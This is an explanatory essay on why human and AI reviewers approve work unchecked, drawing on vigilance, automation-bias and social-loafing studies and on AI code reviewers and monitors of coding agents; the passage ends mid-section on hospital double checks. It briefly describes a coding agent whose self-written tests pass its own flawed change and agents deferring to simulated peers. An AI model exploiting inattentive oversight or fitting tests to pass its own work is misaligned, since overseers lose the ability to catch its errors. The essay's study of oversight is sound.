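# Why reviewers sign off without checking, and how layered oversight of AI outputs can keep its checks real

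## What a sign-off is supposed to guarantee

A sign-off is a recorded approval that lets a piece of work proceed. Auditors sign off accounts, engineers sign off code before it joins a product, and lawmakers increasingly want a person to approve, or at least watch over, what artificial intelligence (AI) produces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces part of that demand to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Organisations often arrange approvals in successive stages of review, or tiers. In some tiers, the reviewer is now an AI reviewer, a model that judges whether to accept another model's output or action. The record of a sign-off shows that a person or model approved the work, but it rarely shows whether they examined it.

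### Three approvals and no reading

A one-line change to a company's login service can collect three approvals and still lock every customer out. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, changes the line, adds a paragraph of description and writes two tests, which pass. It submits the work as a pull request, the package in which programmers propose a change to shared code. An AI reviewer handles the request first, but the company has set it to skip configuration files, and the changed line is in one. The tool opens nothing and posts its usual result, "no problems found". A human reviewer with eleven more requests waiting sees that result and the passing tests, and approves the request. The release manager, who decides what goes out to customers that evening, confirms that the request has both approvals and adds a third.

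Only the agent that wrote that line had read it. Nobody broke a rule. The human reviewer relied on the AI reviewer and the tests, and the release manager relied on the two earlier sign-offs. The tests didn't help because the agent had written them to fit its own idea of what the line should do.

The case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced an AI reviewer meant to catch "the bugs that skims miss". In one incident that Anthropic recounts, a one-line change to a live service looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but it would have broken the service's authentication. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. That reviewer only comments and leaves approval to a person, but the person may still treat its silence as approval. In the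 talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reported that people at OpenAI had begun to rely in this way on the AI reviewer that covers every internal pull request there, and warned that they might take its thumbs-up to mean that code is safe to deploy. Passing tests can have the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests.

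The records do not show how often approvals are this empty. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments from AI reviewers only, and 16% showed some visible trace of a person. The 61% does not measure neglect, because a maintainer who reads every line and approves without commenting leaves the same trace as one who approves without reading. Low visible participation is also not unique to AI-written code. In projects that received both kinds of request, people visibly took part in about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

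Visible comments are also limited evidence of a real review. Of the human comments on AI-written requests, 28% were commands to a coding agent, such as an order to fix a failing test. Duma and colleagues tried to separate real criticism from remarks like "LGTM" (looks good to me) in the remainder, but gave up because their annotators kept disagreeing.

### Four things that "review" covers

In the login case, the company recorded that a human had reviewed the change. But "reviewed" can mean that the person saw the work, understood it, tested it against independent evidence, or had the power to stop it, and any one of these can be true without the others.

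Seeing means having the work itself in view. The login reviewer had only a status light and a description. This matters most with AI agents, which often ask for approval of a plan and then carry out hundreds of small steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

A person can see a change in full and still not know what it does. Trębacz described dismissing a comment from OpenAI's AI reviewer on Trębacz's own code as wrong, then discovering after an hour of digging that it was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade such comments found it hard to tell good ones from bad in systems they did not maintain. Even experts need time to understand a change, so a reviewer who approves one in ten seconds probably understands little of it.

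Testing means comparing the work with something its author did not supply, such as the program's actual behaviour, the source document or the original scan. Understanding the work cannot replace testing, because an account of it can be clear and coherent but still false. In a strictly independent check, the reviewer starts from the original evidence and does not see any earlier reviewer's result. AI reviewers also benefit from outside evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that was given only the changed lines with one that could search the whole code base and run the program. The second model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

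A reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither a mere observer nor someone with "pseudo-options" can provide effective oversight. Pseudo-options include a stop button that does not work and an objection that everyone ignores by default. A release manager who may object, but whose objection never delays a release, has only a pseudo-option. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

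Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for an effective overseer. Two correspond to the distinctions above: enough knowledge of the situation, and causal power over the system or its effects. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the person more than the check. An overseer with enough knowledge and power may still lose focus, as Sterz and colleagues expect of anyone who watches an uneventful fleet of self-driving vehicles all day, or may only want to finish the queue. Most of the dispute about why reviewers sign off without checking concerns these last two conditions and what undermines them.

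A sign-off in the strong sense guarantees all four parts of review, while one in the weak sense shows only that someone with the right permissions pressed a button. Organisations record the weak kind but rely on it as if it were the strong kind, and research has done little to define the difference. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that they routinely invoke human oversight without stating who does the reviewing, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule.

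### Detection, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for signs of trouble and decides when the evidence is strong enough to step in. The detection rate is the share of faulty items the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share of faulty items they pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they reject.

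Suppose that 1,000 items arrive and 20 of them are faulty. One reviewer reads them. Another reads nothing and, to look diligent, rejects one item in twenty at random. On average, the results look like this:

| | Reads the items | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items rejected (of 20) | 15 | 1 |
| Faulty items approved (of 20) | 5 | 19 |
| Sound items rejected (of 980) | 35 | 49 |
| Sound items approved (of 980) | 945 | 931 |
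| Detection rate | 75% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.6% | 5% |
| **Approval rate** | **95%** | **95%** |

A manager who looks only at approval rates cannot tell these two apart. But of the 950 items the reader approved, 5 are faulty, or about 0.5%. Of the 950 the random rejecter approved, 19 are faulty, or 2%. That is the same proportion as before the review, so the random rejecter's approval gives no information about whether an item is faulty.

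High approval rates are especially uninformative when most work is good. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who approves everything without checking approves 100%. The manager cannot tell which rate is right without already knowing how many items are faulty, which is what the review was meant to find out. A low approval rate does not prove careful review either, since a reviewer can reject plenty of sound work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate is not in itself good oversight, and has to be read alongside the time reviewers spend and a close look at individual cases.

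*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate AI agent reviews a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally runs, and approves or denies them. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. If about one request in a hundred deserves refusal, an excellent reviewer would have that approval rate, but so could one that barely checks. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on a set of dangerous actions, and those results are better evidence of how carefully it checks.

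Other published figures are not detection rates, though they can look like them. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, and authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. Both figures cover only the faults a reviewer reported, while a detection rate also has to count the ones it missed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives such a rate for the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. In that retrospective analysis, automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. These bugs had all passed the checks then in place, so they were probably harder to spot than the average fault.

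Some of those misses may be deliberate, because a reviewer that flags more catches more faults and also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half-hour, a comment that would save ten hours if correct is worth posting even at a one-in-ten chance of being correct. A comment that would save only one hour is not worth posting even at a 60% chance. OpenAI knowingly gave up some detection to reduce false alarms from its reviewer, reasoning that developers bypass noisy tools. A clean result from this reviewer means that it found nothing both likely enough and serious enough to mention. A human reviewer who takes a clean result to mean that nothing is wrong is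 reading it in a way its designers did not intend.

### Judges on top of judges

The login case had a simple remedy, since any competent engineer could have opened the file. But some AI output is too long or too difficult for its reviewer to work through. Methods that let people or weaker models supervise more capable systems are called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Three families of these methods matter here.

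A critique model reads another model's output and points out possible faults, so that a person has fewer to find alone. In debate, two models argue for competing answers, and a judge weighs their arguments without having to solve the problem. Recursive supervision breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, or uses models trained on human judgements to help supervise stronger models, and repeats this as the systems grow more capable.

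Debate and the two best-known recursive schemes, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, all date from 2018. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) dates self-critique to 2022. CriticGPT, an OpenAI critique model, followed in June 2024. By December 2025 OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every internal pull request.

Each of these methods places one judge above another. The person at the top relies on what the critic flagged, what the debaters chose to raise, or how the evaluators below scored the work. If that person approves whatever the critic passes, the critic is the only real reviewer. Recchia and colleagues tested how people behave as the top judge when they know that a model is usually but not always right. Their simple protocols gave no overall advantage. In the second of their two studies, participants researched the model's answers online and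 became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and the participants were not experts, so we can infer little about today's systems from the scores, but the tendency to agree with the model came from the participants.

Much already depends on these arrangements, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. It wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated three-quarters of Google's new code that April, "subject to engineers' approval". How well that approval protects against faults depends on what the engineers do before they give it, and several approvals protect better than one only if the reviewers do not all miss the same faults.

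There are four possible explanations for why competent people sign without checking. One is that reviewers stop looking hard after finding nothing wrong in hundreds of items. Another is that each checker counts on the others, as the release manager did. A third is that organisations count signatures and resent the delays that checking causes. The last is a shortage of time, which Naito (2026) formalises in *Flow-by-Flow*: when the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs exceeds the hours available, some items go unread or all of them get less time than they need.

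There are two further arguments for having people check less. The first is that most work should go unchecked, because the effort of reviewing low-risk items outweighs the harm it prevents. The second is that AI should handle routine approvals, because it can read every item at a volume no human team could match.

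## Attention fades when errors are rare

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long held that people are bad at monitoring something that is usually right. They attribute this to limited attention rather than laziness or poor skill. People direct their attention to where it has recently been useful. A reviewer who has checked two hundred items and found nothing has learned, correctly, that the next check will probably find nothing either. Experts have the same kind of attention as everyone else, so on this view a conscientious senior engineer approves a bad change for much the same reason a bored student volunteer would.

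The experiments behind this view measure several different failures. Vigilance declines the longer people keep watch. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even with unlimited time to look. People with several tasks neglect the one a machine is doing for them, which researchers call complacency. In automation bias, people accept what an automated system reports or omits instead of checking for themselves. These failures need different remedies. A rest break may help a tired reviewer, but it does not make faults more common or stop the reviewer from relying on a machine's verdict.

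### Long watches and rare targets

Research on vigilance grew out of the problems of wartime radar operators. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. A double step lasts only a moment, so anyone whose mind wanders then has missed it for good, but someone reviewing a contract or a code change has the work in front of them until they decide to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, and medical screening, where the image stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it.

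Even with unlimited viewing time, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers search for a target in cluttered displays, somewhat like x-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a version with guns and knives. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were spread over 1,000 bags. The earlier example of the two reviewers had the same fault rate of 20 in 1,000, which is not unusually low for work that has already passed automatic tests.

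When targets become rare, searchers seem to give up on empty displays sooner and to require stronger evidence before calling something a target, as Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Requiring stronger evidence also reduces false alarms. A reviewer in this state therefore works faster and raises fewer mistaken objections, but misses more faults. A manager who can see only the speed and the objections would think the review had improved.

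The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on an analysis of millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that gap, since players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Reviewers have the same problem, because someone who rejects a few code changes every week for ordinary bugs may see a broken login check only once in a career.

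As AI improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, but the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found imply that far fewer get through in total. At those rates, a searcher viewing 1,000 displays misses 35 targets if there are 500, and 3 if there are 10. The searcher also catches only 7 targets instead of 465. An organisation whose AI improves in this way relies increasingly on the AI and less on the reviewer, while its records show the same signature on every item. That becomes dangerous if the few remaining errors are the serious ones.

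### Whether the searchers saw the target

Some of these misses may happen because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of displays contained a tool, the group without that key missed 31% of the tools. The group with it missed 27% before corrections and 10% after. They had often pressed "absent" out of habit before they finished judging the display, then noticed the tool just afterwards.

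If this explained the whole effect, organisations could fix much of the problem with a short delay before an approval takes effect and a button to withdraw it. Fleck and Mitroff expected the effect only in fast work. They doubted that rarity explained the cancers radiologists miss, because their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

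Making people slow down has not worked as well as that account suggests it should. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses. Only one raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It used bursts of displays in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. If a searcher's mind is wandering, extra time in front of the display will not help much.

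Changing the task may help more. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which the effect fell dramatically when participants picked out the item most like a target on every display instead of saying whether a target was present. This gave them something to find even when a display had no target. A code reviewer could similarly be asked to name the riskiest line in every change, whether or not anything is wrong with it, though this extrapolates from pictures to code.

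### Radiologists and airport screeners

Most of these searchers were volunteers with nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, at the breast-screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 extra mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal queue under fictitious names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists had between 5 and 30 years of experience, and none reported noticing that a planted case was out of place. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

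The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Besides seeing more cancers, readers in the laboratory knew that they were in a study, and people often take more care when they know they are being tested. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Both points are plausible, so rarity may not explain the whole gap of 18 percentage points. The study is still strong evidence against the idea that training and high stakes protect a reviewer, because the readers in the clinic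 were specialists doing their ordinary job, at their own pace, on cases where they believed a miss could be fatal.

An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Fleck and Mitroff cite in their favour, found that rarity had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. The two results are compatible, because a radiologist may rank scans from least to most suspicious just as well when cancer is rare, yet need a scan to look more suspicious before calling the patient back. A patient whose cancer falls below that higher threshold is still missed.

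Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners looked at x-rays of five sets of bags. Weapons were scarce in every set but the fourth. The screeners got better at detecting weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, when weapons were scarce again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers also notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

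The people in these experiments were all searching for something they could see. A fault in a computer program or a legal argument often has no distinctive look, so the reviewer has to work out what the text does to find it. Rarity probably affects that kind of checking too, but these experiments don't measure how large the effect is.

### When a machine is also watching

A reviewer of AI output usually has some automated help, such as a test suite, a warning light, or an AI reviewer's earlier verdict. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the best-known survey of how such help affects attention, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do by hand. In typical experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engines, and they often failed to notice when that system broke down.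 Participants who had only the engines to watch noticed far more of the breakdowns. People also caught fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it went up and down.

On this account, complacency is a way of dividing attention, and often a sensible one. The human reviewer in the login case had good reason to look at something else, because a queue was waiting.

A series of experiments for NASA measured the effects of this. Skitka, in *Automation*, first tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Over eight flights totaling just over an hour, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. While doing so, they had to press a button for each of 100 events, when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The others also had an automated monitoring aid that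 announced events and displayed what to do about them.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and displayed a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that it could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges on the same screen were always accurate.

An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation despite contradictory information. Students made an average of 3.92 of these errors out of a possible six. Only one student made none, while 23% followed the wrong instruction every time.

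Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. The averages in the report show where the difference came from:

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| **All** | **100** | **83.7** | **88.7** |

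The 6.0 is not in the report but follows from its totals, and it makes sense because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow. The scoring was also more lenient for the silent events than for the rest, since any response, even an incorrect one, counted as noticing the event. This helps explain why unaided students look so much better on the silent events than on the other 88, but it does not affect the comparison between students with and without the aid.

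A company deciding whether to install the aid should look at the bottom row, which favors installing it. Users of the aid failed on about eleven fewer ordinary events and about six more of the twelve awkward ones. But if a failure on an awkward event did twice as much harm as a failure on an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good.

The two middle rows are the relevant ones for a company that relies on a person to catch the aid's mistakes. People with the aid were much worse at noticing the events for which it needed a human check. The students had an accurate map and gauges in front of them and scored 88.7, while a student who obeyed every announcement and did nothing else would have scored 88. They caught some of the aid's mistakes but lost nearly as many points on events it had announced correctly.

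The human reviewer in the login case made an omission error in this sense, because the AI reviewer reported no problems and so nothing prompted the human to open the file.

### What practice and warnings leave in place

These participants were students with a few minutes of practice, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is because more time with a reliable system mostly gives a person more experience of its being right. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in experts and in teams as well as in individuals, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

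In Skitka's second experiment, explaining both kinds of error to participants reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding a second crew member made no difference to either. An attention account would predict that the explanation helps only with commission errors. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a warned person can stop and compare it with the gauges. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts the person to check, so they have to keep checking everything, which is the effort the aid was supposed to save.

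### Wrong grades from a colleague and from an AI

A reviewer who accepts a machine's mistake may not have looked at the work, or may have looked and deferred to the machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to isolating deference. They gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece one student exercise each, in the teacher's own subject, already graded 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right grade was easy to work out. The 5 was always wrong, either three points too low because four answers were correct or three points too high because only one was. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI system had. Each then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

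The label clearly mattered only when the grade was too harsh. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the grade ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the correct one, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the correct grade was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label. When the grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The lenient estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the harsh one, but when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two kinds of error.

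For sign-off, the lenient case is usually the more important one, because it resembles an AI reviewer that passes poor work. In that case, teachers showed no detectable extra deference to the AI. The 5 they were shown was three points off, and even with the answers marked for them, they removed on average only about a third to a half of that error, whether the grade was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Some may have had their own reasons to depart from the official grade. But much of what looks like deference to AI in this experiment would also have appeared if the grades had carried a colleague's name.

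Rarity and fatigue cannot explain these results, because each teacher saw only one exercise and it contained an error. So the attention account is incomplete, and some reviewers accept a wrong verdict with the contrary evidence in front of them. It is less clear why the AI label made harsh grades harder to correct. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The study's analysis also points to perceived ability, but the teachers rated ability after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The results show no sign that familiarity with technology makes people better at overruling it.

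### Whether errors come from too much trust

Reviewers can defer to a machine even when they underestimate its reliability, so giving them accurate figures may not solve the problem. The students in Skitka's study put the aid's reliability at flagging events at about 81%, when it was really 94%, and they were about as pessimistic about its instructions. They also remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Yet when the aid contradicted the gauges, they followed the aid about two times in three.

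The study is poor evidence on whether students who trusted the aid more made more errors, because it had only 39 students and the report's text and table seem to conflict. According to the text, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In the table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors.

Two other attitudes had a clearer link to errors. Students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate, which on the whole it did, committed more errors of both kinds. So did students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Of the attitudes Skitka measured, that one had the strongest correlation with commission errors, at 0.66. The correlation cannot show whether the attitude came before the errors, and students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, when they may have been trying to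 make sense of their own behaviour. Still, a person can know that a machine is fallible, and even underrate it, and stop checking because checking now seems to be the machine's job.

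## Each checker counts on the others

People leave checking to one another as well as to machines. In the login case, the release manager relied on two earlier approvals, and the human reviewer knew a release manager would look at the request later. According to the social explanation, each reviewer checks less carefully because others are also reviewing, so three approvals can involve less checking than one person would have done alone.

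Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. Early research used simple physical tasks, but Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that found it in mental work too. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

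The usual explanation, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) summarises their work. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) lists conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can tell who contributed what, the task seems unimportant, a colleague is good at it, or the contributions duplicate each other. A second review duplicates the first by design, so if the first reviewer did the job well, the second can work just as hard without changing the result.

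Loafing is easy to confuse with fading attention. The careful reader in the earlier example received 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty, and approved 950, of which 5 were faulty. A second reviewer of those 950 would meet a fault about once in 190 items instead of once in 50, and might stop looking hard just because faults were rarer. To demonstrate loafing, an experimenter has to keep the work the same and change only what people believe about who else is doing it.

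### Two people at one set of gauges

In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the flight simulator in 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, both students had to watch the map and gauges. The pilot also steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems that stood in for radio and navigation duties.

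On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible of each kind. Crew size made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events independently, they would both miss only about 0.6 of them. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up, though a small one might not have.

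Skitka also tried to make the students check more, telling some that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and others that they must. A third group also had to verify, but was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors respectively, and only the third did significantly better than the others. For half the crews, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction. This had no effect on either kind of error, perhaps because seeing the word every time didn't help the crews tell which instruction was wrong.

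The crew result fits social loafing, but it could have other causes. Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka did not measure how closely each person monitored the system. The co-pilots may have relied on the pilots to watch the gauges, or they may have been busy doing multiplication.

### A partner behind the partition

Cymek and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, measured checking directly. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. While participants did arithmetic and operated cooling valves, an automated system displayed 144 diagnoses of reaction chambers, such as "temperature high", along with the action it was about to take. Participants could check a diagnosis by clicking to reveal two underlying readings. The system never made a mistake, but participants had been told that it might.

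Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same system from the next workstation, behind a partition. They learned that only the team's result would count, and neither partner could see what the other had checked.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. The gap widened over the session, as those working alone checked slightly more often and those with a partner slightly less. Boredom, tiredness and growing trust in the machine cannot easily explain the gap, because both groups did the same tasks with the same system for the same length of time. The participants with partners also did not report feeling less motivated.

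Cymek and colleagues also counted the diagnoses that at least one member of each pair had checked. Pairs averaged 125, compared with 112 for one person, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both partners had checked as often as the solo participants, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. On these averages, loafing removed about half of the possible gain, and the experiment was too small to show whether the other half was real. The researchers' conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person therefore goes further than their figures support.

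The Berlin group also tested whether people check more when they expect someone to find out how much they checked. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) gave 46 people a similar set of tasks. Those who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. The effect was smaller among people who expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and report it to them.

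Two later experiments gave a clearer result. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who shared the monitoring and did not expect individual feedback detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Pairs of them did no better than one person working alone. But people who shared the task and expected individual feedback checked about as much as those working alone, and their pairs began to show an advantage over one person.

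The experiment changed whether each person expected someone to see their own share of the work. Fading attention does not explain this difference well, and the feedback could not have taught anyone where to look because it was due after the experiment. An ordinary approval record shows only who signed, so it does little to make reviewers expect that anyone will see their own share of the checking.

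### Second in line

In most organisations, reviewers work one after another, and later reviewers can see what earlier ones decided. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) describes an experiment on this arrangement. Participants checked the quality of chemical products, either alone or after a colleague had checked them. Those who could see that the colleague was almost always right checked less and less often. As a result, they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

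A second checker who loafs can still be better than none. If the first reviewer works as hard as they would alone, any fault the second one catches that the first missed is a gain.

The arrangement can still do harm if the first reviewer relaxes because someone else will look later. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied how a person's position in a series of checks affects their work on a routine error-checking task. Backup checks could strengthen accountability or obscure it, depending on how the system was set up. People who were more accountable could become more accurate and spend more time on the task. So an organisation that adds a final reviewer also needs to know whether earlier reviewers have begun to check less.

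*Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults over about 90 minutes. One group worked alone, while the other believed that a robotic arm had already inspected the boards and put red marks around the defects. The arm had only moved as if it were photographing some boards, but none of the participants expressed doubts about it.

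For the first 240 images, the marks were perfect. In the last 80 images, 5 of the 24 defects had no mark. Students who believed they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5, while students working alone found 4.2.

The two groups seemed to search equally hard. Participants saw blurred images and used the mouse to move a small clear window over them, which let the researchers record how much they uncovered. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and their responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that students working with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. A supervisor who measured time spent or pages opened would not have noticed anything wrong.

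It is less clear that the cause was social. By the time the robot's marks failed, the people working with it had seen 240 images with no unmarked defects, while the solo group had already had 72 defects to find. The low-prevalence effect could produce the same misses without any feeling of shared responsibility. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the difference would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. The researchers used a more lenient one-sided test, which is defensible because they had predicted the direction of the difference.

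The robot's partners ended up with about 22 of the 24 defects in the last set of images if they kept all its correct marks. People working alone typically found about 80%, or 19 of 24. Like Skitka's automated aid, the robot improved overall results but made people worse at catching its mistakes.

*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for people following a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. This behaviour could come from limited attention as easily as from the social cause the name suggests. Something similar may happen between AI systems. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that skip the reasoning a problem needs and agree with a simulated crowd of peers.

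In three of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine being on a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake. Participants accepted more of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a human colleague. If people loafed beside a machine because they saw it as the responsible party, we might expect the opposite result.

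These were imagined cases, and accepting blame afterwards is different from checking beforehand. In the circuit-board experiment, people said they felt responsible for the search but still missed defects they had brought into view. An organisation that names a person as accountable for an AI system's work may make that person feel responsible without getting a better check.

### Double checks in a children's hospital

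Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. The second check can be independent, starting from the original order, or primed, meaning that the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and ask, "Is this five millilitres?" The second nurse can then easily confirm the volume without checking whether five millilitres is the right dose.

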